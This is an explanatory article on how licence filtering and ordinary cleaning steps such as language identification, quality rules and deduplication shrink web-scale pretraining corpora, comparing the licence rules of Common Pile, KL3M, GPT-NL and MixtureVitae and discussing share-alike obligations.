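# How licence filtering shrinks web-scale pretraining corpora, and what is traded between provenance and scale

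## What a pretraining corpus is and what a licence allows

A pretraining corpus is the enormous body of text used to train a language model. Licence filtering means choosing that text by the terms on which its rights holders released it. Most of the text comes from web pages whose owners never stated any terms, so a developer who keeps only text with clear permission gives up most of the web. In return, the developer gets a better record of provenance, which covers where each document came from, who holds the rights in it and on what terms others may use it.

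### Pretraining and tokens

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, distinguishes pretraining from fine-tuning, a later phase in which developers adapt the model to follow instructions more reliably. Pretraining takes far more text than people could write, label or check for the purpose, so developers have to use software to sort it by licence as well as by quality.

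Corpus sizes are reported in either bytes or tokens, so comparing them requires a conversion rate. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026), a paper on model design, gives 0.24 tokens per byte for prose, or about four bytes per token. The published counts for *Dolma*, a corpus of about three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2), show a similar rate. Its 9,022 gigabytes of web pages came to 2,281 billion tokens, which is also about four bytes per token, and about 1.3 tokens per word. Source code in the same corpus averaged only 2.5 bytes per token.

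These ratios are approximate because developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a training run of 12.5 trillion tokens, which would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared. A difference of a fifth between the token counts of two corpora may therefore come from the tokenizers alone.

The largest training runs with published totals use tens of trillions of tokens. Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, twice as many tokens as the previous generation (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Some of the text was extracted from PDF-like documents using text recognition, and some was synthetic, meaning it was generated by other models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 32 and 33 trillion tokens for its two models. OpenAI trained GPT-2, from 2019, on 40 gigabytes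 of web text, or about ten billion tokens at the rate above.

Collections of openly licensed text are far smaller. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes, which they believed to be the largest such collection to date. That is very roughly two or three trillion tokens before cleaning.

Companies disclose the size of a pretraining corpus more readily than its contents. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) usually still keeps the detailed make-up of the corpus private. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues make the same complaint about the models Llama 3 and Mixtral, and they respond with FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens from the company Hugging Face. Outsiders can count what each filtering step removes only where somebody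 has published the corpus or the method for building it.

### Common Crawl and its snapshots

FineWeb, like many public corpora, starts from Common Crawl, a small US nonprofit that has copied billions of web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. The nonprofit releases them in dated snapshots, roughly one a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages for that month, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). Most of that is page code. The extracted text takes up 5.84 tebibytes compressed, compared with 84.78 for the full captures. In the year before, the snapshots ranged from 1.97 billion pages in March 2026 to 2.61 billion in October 2025, according to Common Crawl's announcements.

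Snapshots overlap, so combining them yields less new text than their page counts suggest. Only 0.7 billion of the addresses in the August snapshot were new to the archive. The crawler had visited the other two thirds before, though some of those pages will have changed since. FineWeb draws on 96 snapshots, so a long-lived article could have been captured many times, and deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical documents, has to discard a lot of text.

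Common Crawl's archive covers only part of the web, though people sometimes describe it as the entire internet. Its crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, the content leans heavily towards English, and a growing number of sites, including Facebook and the New York Times, block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that the archive was "very, very small" compared with the number of web addresses in existence.

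The *FineWeb Datasheet* reproduces a record from October 2021 that illustrates what the archive preserves about a page. The record holds 69 tokens of text from a British recipe site, along with the page's address, the time of the crawl, the name of the snapshot, the location of the original file and a score for how confidently software identified the language as English. It has no field for the author or the licence, so it shows where and when the text was collected but lacks the information a licence filter needs.

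### Copyright by default

Whoever wrote the paragraph about the dessert owns the copyright without having to register it or add a notice. Details vary by country, but copyright typically covers original, creative work once its author has fixed it in a lasting form, including a digital one. According to Kandpal and colleagues, the author then has exclusive rights, with certain exceptions, to copy, distribute and adapt the work. A page without a licence therefore gives no permission to reuse its text, even if anyone can open it in a browser.

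An "unlicensed" page is one whose owner has not granted permission to use it. Using it without permission may still be legal, depending on the jurisdiction and the use. Some jurisdictions exempt text and data mining from copyright, and American developers invoke fair use, whose application to training is the subject of numerous lawsuits.

Works in the public domain have no copyright owner to ask for permission. They include works whose copyright has expired, works that never qualified for copyright and works whose owners waived it. In the United States, books published before 1929 were in the public domain when Kandpal and colleagues assembled their collection in late 2024, and the cutoff moves forward a year every January. Text that federal employees write for the government is an example of work that never qualified. A document can also be only partly in the public domain, as when a government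 report quotes a book that is still in copyright.

### What the common licences permit

A licence is the owner's permission, given in advance to anyone who keeps to its conditions. For prose the usual ones come from Creative Commons (CC), a nonprofit whose licences date from 2002. Harris (2026), in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, counts six current licences and two public domain tools. The six are combinations of four conditions:

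- BY: users must credit the author.
- SA, or share-alike: anyone who shares an adapted version must release it on the same terms.
- NC: no commercial use.
- ND: no sharing of adapted versions.

All six Creative Commons licences include BY, and SA cannot be combined with ND, so the six are BY, BY-SA, BY-NC, BY-NC-SA, BY-ND and BY-NC-ND. Of the two public domain tools, CC0 lets owners waive their rights, and the Public Domain Mark labels works that are already free of copyright. Baack's study is licensed under CC BY, so anyone may remix, build on and redistribute it, even for profit, as long as they credit the author.

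The MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 software licences let anyone reuse code, including commercially, if they keep the copyright and licence notices with it. The GNU General Public License (GPL) adds a share-alike condition, which programmers usually call copyleft.

Kandpal and colleagues use the Open Definition 2.1, a standard from the Open Knowledge Foundation, to decide which of these count as open. Under this standard, people must be free to access, use, modify and share a work for any purpose. Licences may require credit or share-alike, but they may not include an NC condition, which rules out commercial use, or an ND condition, which stops people from sharing modified versions. Openly licensed text is text whose rights holder released it on terms that meet this standard. Permissively licensed text is the part of it without a share-alike condition, such as text under CC BY or code under MIT.

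| Status | Must users give credit? | Commercial use | Sharing adapted versions | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain, CC0 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CC BY | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CC BY-SA | Yes | Yes | On the same terms | Yes |
| CC BY-NC | Yes | No | Non-commercially | No |
| CC BY-ND | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIT, BSD, Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPL | Keep the notices | Yes | On the same terms | Yes |
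| No licence | No permission | No permission | No permission | No |

How well these terms fit model training is less settled. Creative Commons developed its advice to authors with people reusing each other's work in mind. Harris reports that when the organisation reviewed that advice for AI, it left the substance almost unchanged but conceded that licensing alone cannot solve every problem that AI raises. It is developing a separate framework, CC Signals, that would let owners state what they expect of AI developers.

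An open licence is good evidence of permission, but weaker evidence that the author would have welcomed the use of their work to train a language model. Most open licences extend to media and formats that did not exist when the owner chose them, but Kandpal and colleagues concede that an owner who picked CC BY for a blog years ago may not have had language models in mind. It is also hard to credit authors for a model's output. A developer can pass on their names with a dataset, but tracing the output back to the documents that shaped it is still a research problem.

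### Text anyone can download, licensed text and licensed collections

Common Crawl's archive and FineWeb are both free to download, and FineWeb also has an open licence. Neither the free access nor the licence determines whether anyone may reuse the paragraph about the dessert.

Openly available text is any text a crawler can reach, and its owner may have granted no permission beyond viewing it. The same is largely true of text on a site that has not opted out, meaning the site has not told crawlers or AI developers to keep away, because an owner who has not objected has not necessarily granted a licence. Text is openly licensed only if the rights holder has released it on open terms.

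FineWeb's licence is different because it applies to the collection. Hugging Face released the corpus under the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By). The compiler of a database can hold copyright in the way it arranged the material and, under a 1996 European directive, a separate right over the extraction and reuse of substantial parts. ODC-By lets others exercise those rights in return for credit. Open Data Commons, which publishes the licence, states in the preamble that it governs the database "and not the contents of the Database individually".

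The licence uses the example of a database of images, where applying ODC-By to the whole database would leave the copyright in each image untouched. The preamble suggests that compilers may want to add a second licence for the contents. Only a compiler with the right to license the contents can do this, and Hugging Face does not have that right for billions of other people's web pages. ODC-By also disclaims any warranty that the database does not infringe anyone's rights.

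Dolma shows the difference, because its licence changed while its documents stayed the same. In April 2024 Ai2 replaced Dolma's original ImpACT licence with ODC-By. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) told users that they could now copy, modify and redistribute the dataset if they included a notice saying where the material came from. The switch didn't change any web author's rights. Version 1.6, released that January, held 2,281 billion tokens of Common Crawl pages and 89 billion from Reddit, compared with 4.3 billion from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, whose contributors do license their text openly. The dataset has one licence for all of these sources, but Ai2 tells users on the dataset's page that the licences and terms of the original sources still bind them.

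HPLT (2023), a European project that also distributes web text, states more bluntly that it owns none of the text and licenses only the "actual packaging", under CC0. Someone searching a dataset catalogue for "CC0" could find the corpus and mistake its text for public domain writing.

Licence terms can differ within a single paper. Authors who post to the preprint server arXiv choose the licence for their full text, but arXiv distributes every abstract under CC0. Kandpal and colleagues could therefore include all the abstracts, but had to check each article's licence before using its full text.

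### The steps a document passes through

A developer who wants openly licensed text has to do the cleaning that any web corpus needs and also establish the licence terms of each document, or at least each source. The first four steps below broadly follow the *FineWeb Datasheet*. One reason to move the licence steps earlier is that software that strips menus and footers from a page may also strip the licence notice.

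1. A crawler copies the page, and Common Crawl publishes the copy in a snapshot.
2. The developer discards pages from unwanted addresses and extracts the main text from the code of the rest.
3. Filters remove text in other languages, then text that is repetitive or of low quality.
4. Deduplication removes identical and nearly identical documents.
5. The developer decides which licences to accept.
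6. Software searches the page for a licence marker, meaning a link, tag, badge or phrase that names a licence, or takes the licence from an archive's catalogue.
7. The developer checks the source, both for markers that cover only a picture on the page and for licence laundering, in which someone redistributes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give.
8. The developer decides how much weight each surviving source gets and how often to repeat it, and the tokenizer turns the text into tokens for training.

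## How much text ordinary web filtering removes

Developers discard most of the web text they start with even when they don't check licences. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's account of its Olmo 3 models, reports that cleaning reduced 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion, keeping 3.8%. Licence filtering adds to losses like these, but ordinary filtering would have removed some of the pages it rejects anyway.

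### From page code to English text

Developers usually begin with web addresses, because they can reject an address without processing the page. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues blocked 4.6 million domains, nearly all of them pornographic, when they built RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models (*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, 2023). They also blocked Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv so that others could combine RefinedWeb with curated collections of those sites without duplicating text. Contributors to Wikipedia and Stack Exchange license their text openly, so this step removed some of the best openly licensed text on the web.

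Text extraction, the next step, barely changes the number of documents but can halve the amount of text in them. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) compared several extraction programs on the same 10,000 files from a December 2025 snapshot. Resiliparse produced 279.4 billion tokens and Trafilatura 136.7 billion. Small models trained on Trafilatura's output scored higher on benchmarks (43.3% against 40.9%), but Trafilatura took seven times as long to run as Resiliparse. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found little difference in the resulting models and chose Resiliparse for its corpus, DCLM, because it was faster. Trafilatura tries to keep only the main content of a page, so it can drop a licence notice along with the footer.

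A language classifier then scores each document, and RefinedWeb and FineWeb both exclude those that score below 0.65 for English. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of extracted documents passed that threshold in FineWeb, and it builds a multilingual corpus from the other 60%. English has a smaller share when counted in tokens. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied an English filter to a random sample of Common Crawl and kept 28.2% of the tokens. Part of the gap probably comes from the tokenizer, since one built mainly for English splits text in other languages into more tokens.

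### Rules and quality classifiers

The English documents then go through a series of tests that take little compute. Most developers borrow rules from MassiveText, the corpus used to train DeepMind's Gopher model. These rules reject documents that are very short or very long, have too many symbols per word, or repeat the same lines and phrases. They easily filter out keyword lists and machine-generated spam. In RefinedWeb, these rules and some line-level corrections removed about half of what remained after language filtering.

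It takes an experiment to find out whether a filtering rule's benefit justifies the text it removes. While building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues tested the rules of C4, an older web corpus. One rule, which deletes every line that lacks closing punctuation, improved one benchmark more than any other single C4 rule but removed around 30% of all tokens. They left it out and adopted the rest, which removed about 7%. They then devised three rules of their own, covering unpunctuated lines (which removed 10.1% of tokens), duplicated lines (12.5%) and very short lines (3.7%). Together, the three removed about 22%, less than their 26% sum, because some documents fail more than one test.

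Much of the loss comes from rejecting whole documents for a few bad lines. When Gowtham and colleagues added a standard set of document-level filters to their own pipeline, the tokens left after deduplication fell from 42.4 billion to 23.4 billion. A version that deleted more of the bad lines and rejected fewer documents kept 27.2 billion, and the models trained on it scored slightly higher.

Quality classifiers remove even more text. For DCLM, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them ordinary web pages and half examples of good text from instruction data and high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They kept the top 10% of documents by score, because models trained on the top 15% or 20% did worse. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a Llama 3 model grade 460,000 pages for educational value, trained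 a smaller model to imitate the grades, and kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, rose from 33% to 37%, but the subset holds proportionally less text about business, entertainment and travel.

### How deduplication finds copies

The simplest method removes exact copies. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) converted each document to lower case, collapsed its spaces and computed a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on every character. It kept the first document with each hash, which left 1,182,360 of 1,372,052 documents, or 86.17%. Changing a single letter produces a different hash, so this method misses a copy with a new date or footer.

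MinHash finds near copies by comparing n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. For example, the instructions "bake the tart until the top is golden" and "bake the tart until the top is brown" each have six three-word runs. They share five, from "bake the tart" to "the top is", and each has one of its own, which makes seven different runs. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared runs divided by the number of different runs, is 5/7, or 0.71. A small edit lowers the similarity less in a longer text. If someone changes one word in the middle of a 100-word recipe, the two versions share 91 of their 101 different five-word runs, for a similarity of 0.90.

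Nobody can compare billions of documents pair by pair, so MinHash estimates the similarity from short signatures. The software runs every n-gram of a document through a hash function and keeps only the smallest value, then repeats this with many other hash functions. The chance that two documents share a given smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, s. The software sorts the values into r buckets of b values each, and treats two documents as duplicates if all the values in at least one bucket match. The probability of that is

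P = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r

FineWeb's developers used 14 buckets of 8 hashes. By the formula, this catches 77% of pairs with a similarity of 0.75, 92% at 0.8 and only 5% at 0.5. RefinedWeb's 450 buckets of 20 catch 76% at 0.75 and 99.4% at 0.8. This cut-off is sharper but requires 80 times as many hashes. For both corpora, the software then joined overlapping pairs into clusters and kept one random document from each.

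A Bloom filter saves memory by not storing the text it has seen. It is a long row of bits that all start at zero. For each n-gram, several hash functions pick positions in the row, and the software sets those bits to one. If all the bits for a new n-gram are already one, the software treats it as a repeat, with a small risk of error. Gowtham and colleagues drop paragraphs made up largely of repeated n-grams, and documents with enough such paragraphs. Li and colleagues found that their Bloom filter method and a MinHash pipeline produced equally good models, and chose the Bloom filter for DCLM because it scales more easily to more than ten terabytes of text.

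Some developers also search for long passages that recur word for word in otherwise different documents. RefinedWeb's developers deleted every copy of any repeated passage longer than 50 tokens. Ai2 set its threshold at 500 bytes and kept at least one copy of each passage.

### Published losses

In RefinedWeb, 48% of documents remained after address filtering, text extraction and language identification, and 23% remained after the quality rules. Deduplication halved what was left, so nearly 90% of the original crawl was removed. These percentages are based on document counts up to the language step and token counts after it. *RefinedWeb* and a later paper on the same models, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), both summarise the losses as 50% for language, 24% "of remaining" for quality and 12% for duplicates. The last two percentages must be shares of the original crawl,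 because if they were shares of what remained at each step, a third of the crawl would have survived.

FineWeb's published counts start at 36 trillion tokens, after language identification and the first set of rules. Deduplication within each snapshot reduced this to 20 trillion, and the C4 and custom rules reduced it to 15 trillion, or 42% of the initial count. The 15 trillion tokens include repeated text, because an article that Common Crawl captured in several snapshots can appear several times.

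Penedo and colleagues first tried to deduplicate across all 96 snapshots, working back from the newest. That left only 4 trillion tokens, removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and barely improved the models. To find out why, they trained one model on the text kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text removed from it, which they first deduplicated on its own. The removed text produced the better model. The kept text included more advertising and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages stay online and turn up again in later snapshots, while much of the junk appears only once.

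For DCLM, Li and colleagues cut 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, keeping 1.6%. When Mohri and colleagues ran the DCLM code on their random sample, 13% of the tokens remained after the language filter and the rules, and 2.1% remained after deduplication and the classifier. The final share is slightly higher than in DCLM, perhaps because a small sample contains fewer copies of the same page.

The share of data removed by a single step varies far more than these totals. Deduplication removed 90.2% of the data that reached it in *WanJuan-CC* (2024), compared with half in RefinedWeb. WanJuan-CC, an English corpus, ended with 1.48% of its original volume. For *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, rules reduced 1.65 billion documents to 731 million. A quality classifier and deduplication across 71 archive collections then cut 176 billion tokens to 41 billion.

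Ai2's counts for Olmo 3 use documents throughout, which makes them easier to follow:

| Step | Documents entering (billions) | Documents leaving (billions) | Retention rate, by document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and English filter | 252.6 | 38.8 | 15% |
| Exact deduplication | 38.7 | 12.8 | 33% |
| MinHash deduplication | 12.8 | 9.8 | 77% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.8 | 9.7 | 99% |
| All steps | 252.6 | 9.7 | 3.8% |

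The last step removed hardly any documents but 14% of the bytes. This left a pool of 8.14 trillion tokens, from which Ai2 selected by topic and quality. The web part of its final training mix drew on 3.15 billion different documents, 1.2% of the starting number.

### Why the order of steps matters

Total retention is the product of the rates for the individual steps:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Here each r is the share of its input that a step keeps. Every rate is conditional on the steps before it, and the product is exact only if all the rates count the same unit. Rates measured separately on raw text cannot be multiplied this way. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, when each filter was applied alone, the English filter kept 28.2% of tokens, a repetition filter 45.3%, and a filter for common English words 50.4%. If the three were independent, 6.4% would pass all of them, but 13% passed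 these three and several others because the filters reject many of the same pages.

The overlap between filters makes it hard to say how much text any one step removes. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pages, of which 500 would fail a quality filter, 900 would fail a licence filter and 470 would fail both.

| Order | Loss at the quality filter | Loss at the licence filter | Pages left |
|---|---|---|---|
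| Quality first | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 430 of 500 (86%) | 70 |
| Licence first | 30 of 100 (30%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 70 |

The same 70 pages survive in either order, but the licence filter is recorded as removing 430 pages in one order and 900 in the other. The same problem affects comparisons between real pipelines. RefinedWeb's developers identified languages before they applied their rules, so a spam page in Russian counted as a loss to the language step. Ai2 ran its English filter for Olmo 3 after most of the other rules, so the same page would have counted as a loss to whichever rule removed it first. Developers mostly choose the order to save money. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a German-first model, places the filters that discard the most text early so that later steps have less to process.

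Filters keep the same documents in any order only if each one scores documents individually against a fixed threshold and leaves their text unchanged. DCLM's classifier does not meet this condition when it keeps the top 10%, because the cutoff depends on which documents it is given. Running it before a licence filter selects the best pages on the web, few of which may carry a licence, while running it afterwards selects the best of the licensed pages.

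Deduplication also breaks the condition, because whether a document survives depends on which other documents are present. Suppose an author posts an essay with a CC BY link and two other sites copy it without the link. If deduplication runs first and keeps a copy at random, as in RefinedWeb and FineWeb, the licensed copy survives one time in three. Otherwise the licence filter discards the remaining copy, and the corpus loses an essay whose author had given permission. If the licence filter runs first, the essay always survives. Ai2's MinHash step keeps the most recently crawled copy, which could be any of the three.

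Filtering by licence before removing duplicates can also cause a problem. If the only copy with a CC BY link is a product of licence laundering, the filter keeps that copy and discards the ones that would have exposed the laundering. A developer can avoid the problems with either order by grouping the duplicates first, recording the address and licence marker of every copy, and then choosing which to keep.

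Licence notices are a common kind of duplicate text. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues give licences as an example of the repeated boilerplate that deduplication should catch, and their rule against repeated passages longer than 50 tokens would delete the full MIT licence from every page that reproduced it. A developer who wants to use such notices therefore has to read them before deduplication. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) selected their corpus, *MixtureVitae*, partly by licence, and chose not to remove near copies across its sources, to preserve variety.

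### Training on the unfiltered pool

Developers filter on the assumption that less but better text trains a better model. The benchmark results above support this for developers who have more text than they have the computing power to train on. Mohri and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which text is scarce and computing power is plentiful.

They drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens from DCLM's unfiltered collection and made five filtered versions. Three each used one of the filters described above, one used the full set of RefinedWeb-style rules, and one used the whole DCLM pipeline. They trained models of several sizes on each version for increasingly long runs, repeating the data as needed. They scored each model by its loss, or error in predicting the next token, on two cleaned web corpora and a set of synthetic texts. These test texts should, if anything, have favoured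 the filtered versions.

With little computing power, the unfiltered pool gave the worst results. For models of 330 million parameters or more, it gave better results than all five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. A model of 15 million parameters showed no sign of reaching it against the four looser filters. The DCLM version contained only 2.1% of the pool, or about 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM text. The unfiltered pool still gave better results.

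They then deliberately worsened the pool by adding web documents with the words in random order, in amounts up to eight times the pool's size. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with every amount except the largest, and with that amount it was still improving when training stopped. They argue that a large model has enough capacity to keep poor text from interfering with good text, and can still learn from a scrambled page which words occur together. They expect false statements that look like good text to do harm, but in a brief search on four academic subjects they found far more documents that supported the correct answers than contradicted them.

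As the pool grows, unfiltered text needs much more training to outperform filtered text. A model of one billion parameters needed about one pass over the unfiltered 670-million-token pool to beat the RefinedWeb-style version, three passes over a pool of two billion tokens and ten over a pool of ten billion. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that skipping the filters would start to give better results at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite.

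This is a long extrapolation, because the largest pool tested was 24,000 times smaller than the full collection and the largest model had seven billion parameters. Small random samples also contain few duplicates, so the experiments are weak evidence against deduplication. The text dates from before 2023, when the web held much less AI-generated writing.

The study suggests that the loss from discarding text grows with the computing power available. A quality filter can at least help when computing power is limited, but a licence filter selects for permission, so it can remove a good page as easily as a bad one. Mohri and colleagues did not test licence filters, but they found that unfiltered text overtakes filtered text sooner when the pool is smaller. This hints that a developer with a small stock of licensed text may do better to relax the quality rules than to apply those that suit a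 corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

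## Which licences a corpus accepts

The amount of licensed text available to a developer depends first on which licences the developer accepts. Developers decide this before any software examines a page, and the decision can remove a whole site at once. A developer who rejects CC BY-SA, for example, loses every Wikipedia article, regardless of quality. Four published corpora each have a stated licence rule. All four rules allow public domain works and, with small exceptions, exclude text with NC or ND conditions. They differ on share-alike text, most CC BY text and government websites that state no licence.

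### Four acceptance rules

Kandpal and colleagues apply the Open Definition to the Common Pile, so they accept CC BY-SA text but exclude text with non-commercial (NC) or no-derivatives (ND) conditions. They also leave out text written by language models, because nobody has established whether a developer may openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, describe a stricter rule. They put each source through three tests in order and accept it as soon as it passes one:

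1. The work never had copyright. In the United States this covers the work of federal employees and official legal texts such as statutes and judgments.
2. The work has since entered the public domain. The 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* passes, while recent editions do not. Patents and CC0 works also pass.
3. The licence leaves users free enough. It must allow commercial use and adaptation, carry no share-alike condition, require only credit that a developer can realistically give, and contain no ban on scraping or machine learning.

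CC BY text passes the licence test only where a developer can credit a single body for a large collection, as with European Union documents. Only three of KL3M's 16 sources qualify this way: American company filings, the EU's Official Journal and British legislation. The test involves considerable judgement, as the British case shows. Bommarito and colleagues say the UK's Open Government Licence is an obstacle to training because it restricts computational analysis, but they accept British legislation under the same licence as "CC-BY compatible".

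The GPT-NL Public Corpus is the public part of the training text for GPT-NL, a Dutch model funded by the country's Ministry of Economic Affairs. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues accept only public domain, CC0 and CC BY text. For code, they accept Apache 2.0, MIT, BSD and the Unlicense, which waives copyright.

KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents, and Kandpal and colleagues attribute this to its exclusion of CC BY-SA. Its treatment of CC BY probably matters more. GPT-NL's developers also exclude CC BY-SA, but they accept CC BY, which allowed them to include 48 billion tokens of English academic text.

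Nguyen and colleagues sort the sources of MixtureVitae into three tiers of legal risk:

- Tier 1 holds text under explicit open licences, public domain text, and synthetic text that openly licensed models generated from such sources.
- Tier 2 holds code from The Stack v1, a collection of GitHub repositories. Its compilers looked for a licence covering each repository as a whole, so individual files may be on other terms.
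- Tier 3 holds government and civic works, including websites that state no licence.

MixtureVitae describes its corpus as "permissive-first" but uses "permissive" loosely, since its list of about 50 approved sites includes Wikipedia, which has a share-alike licence. Its web text comes from those sites and from a list of government domains, excluding government pages that contain "Copyright ©". It also includes pages from elsewhere that contain a phrase such as "CC-BY-SA" and no restrictive phrase such as "all rights reserved".

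These keyword rules can wrongly accept or reject a page. A government page with no copyright notice can pass even if someone holds the copyright. A city website whose footer reads "Copyright ©" and then offers the text under CC BY would fail, although its owner has given permission.

About 11 billion of MixtureVitae's 211 billion tokens come from government websites other than US federal ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that governments publish such text for the public to use, and that training on it is unlikely to hurt any market for it. They rely on American fair use and the EU's exception for text and data mining. Both are grounds for using text without permission, so the text is openly available rather than openly licensed. They also treat every address ending in .gov as federal, but American states and cities use .gov too, and the federal exemption from copyright does not cover their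 work.

### Four documents under the four rules

The table shows the legal status of a Wikipedia article, a page written by staff at a US federal agency, a blog post under CC BY-NC and a code repository under the MIT licence. It does not cover their language or quality.

| Document | Common Pile | KL3M | GPT-NL | MixtureVitae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article (CC BY-SA) | In | Out | Out | In |
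| US agency page (public domain) | In | In | In | In |
| Blog post (CC BY-NC) | Out | Out | Out | Probably out |
| Repository (MIT) | In | Unclear | In | In, as tier 2 |

It is unclear whether KL3M's rule would accept the repository, because the MIT licence requires users to keep its notice, and a model's developer may not be able to do that for every repository. KL3M's sources include no code collection, so the published material does not resolve the question. The blog post fits none of MixtureVitae's tiers, but a simple search for "CC-BY" would also match "CC-BY-NC" unless the software excluded it. The agency page would fail MixtureVitae's keyword check if its footer said "all rights reserved".

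### The argument against share-alike text

Van Oort and colleagues exclude Wikipedia for a reason that has nothing to do with its quality. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training transforms text into a model's weights, and models can memorise some passages. A model could therefore be a derivative work, meaning an adaptation, of its training text.
2. Under CC BY-SA, anyone who shares an adaptation must release it on the same terms.
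3. Anyone who shares a model trained on CC BY-SA text may therefore have to put the model under CC BY-SA.
4. GPT-NL's developers want a model suitable for commercial use and do not want to take on that obligation.
5. Wikipedia's text is under CC BY-SA, so they leave it out.

If a model is an adaptation of its training text, CC BY-SA would allow anyone to sell the model, but it would also let every recipient copy, adapt and redistribute it, which would make it hard to charge for. The same assumption also rules out no-derivatives (ND) text. Van Oort and colleagues present it as a cautious starting point because the law is unsettled, and they replace Wikipedia with sentences generated from Wikidata, a CC0 database of facts.

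Courts have so far disagreed on whether a model contains its training data. Hollich's *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* reports that a British ruling held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it stores no copies of works. A German ruling held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because ChatGPT's model stored song lyrics. Even under the German ruling, a model that has memorised some lyrics is not obviously an adaptation of every article in its training data. But a developer cannot check in advance which articles a model will memorise. Creative Commons notes that the only current way to detect memorisation is to find outputs that closely match the originals.

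A broader objection is that the licence may not apply to training at all. Creative Commons' analysis is that licence conditions matter only where copyright law requires permission, so a developer covered by an exception can ignore them. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) states that the conditions do not apply to AI training in many cases but might in others. Where training does need permission, the conditions take effect at different points. Creative Commons also advises developers who want to follow the licences even where the law does not require it, and warns that this will probably mean doing more than necessary.

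| Condition | When it applies, if permission is needed | Cautious way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| BY | On publicly sharing the work or an adaptation | Link to the source of the dataset, and to the specific work where possible |
| SA | On publicly sharing an adaptation | Put a shared model or output under the same licence |
| NC | On any use | Avoid commercial gain at every stage |
| ND | On publicly sharing an adaptation | Do not train on the work |

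On this analysis, a company that trained on Wikipedia and kept both the model and its output in-house would have no share-alike obligation. A company that published the weights might have one, if training needed permission and the model counted as an adaptation. GPT-NL's developers are guarding against this second case.

Bommarito and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Wikipedia through contract law. They argue that a licence is also a contract, so a developer could be liable for breaking its terms even if fair use excused the copying. They cite a survey of 279 cases in which American courts mostly took the view that copyright law does not displace contract claims, though they concede that courts and scholars are divided. Creative Commons describes its licences as copyright licences that apply only where copyright does. If Bommarito and colleagues are right, a copyright exception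 alone would not free a developer from share-alike.

GPT-NL's position has its own weakness. If a model is an adaptation of its training text, developers who share the model must also credit every author whose CC BY text it was trained on. Creative Commons' *Attribution and AI Outputs* (2026) points out that one web page can combine text, comments and images from different people, and that the developer may know nothing about them.

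A link to the dataset would be enough under Creative Commons' cautious advice. But the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Bommarito and colleagues that a general notice to customers would be inadequate and that the notice would have to reach everyone who receives the content. By that standard, CC BY text is nearly as hard to use as Wikipedia, which helps explain why KL3M contains so little CC BY text.

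GPT-NL's developers rely on a lenient reading of the credit requirement and a strict reading of share-alike. A practical argument for this is that a developer can add missing credits later, whereas a share-alike obligation could determine who may copy and use the finished model.

Excluding share-alike text also does little for the people who chose that condition. Szkalej and Senftleben's *Share Alike and ML* says many shared-knowledge projects rely on it to prevent misappropriation. Rights holders in the EU could try to extend the condition to AI by opting out of the text and data mining exception and allowing training only on share-alike terms. Developers would have to pass those terms on to everyone who received the model.

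### How much text the exclusion removes

The effect of excluding share-alike text can be estimated from corpora that accept it and publish their licence counts. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, describe a multilingual collection of 1,998.6 billion tokens from the French company PleIAs. Their counts for the ten most common licences give the following retention rates, by token:

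| Text kept | Billions of tokens | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All ten licence types | 1,750.9 | 87.6% |
| Without CC BY-SA | 1,676.1 | 83.9% |
| Without CC BY-SA or CC BY | 1,386.2 | 69.4% |
| Public domain and CC0 only | 1,140.4 | 57.1% |

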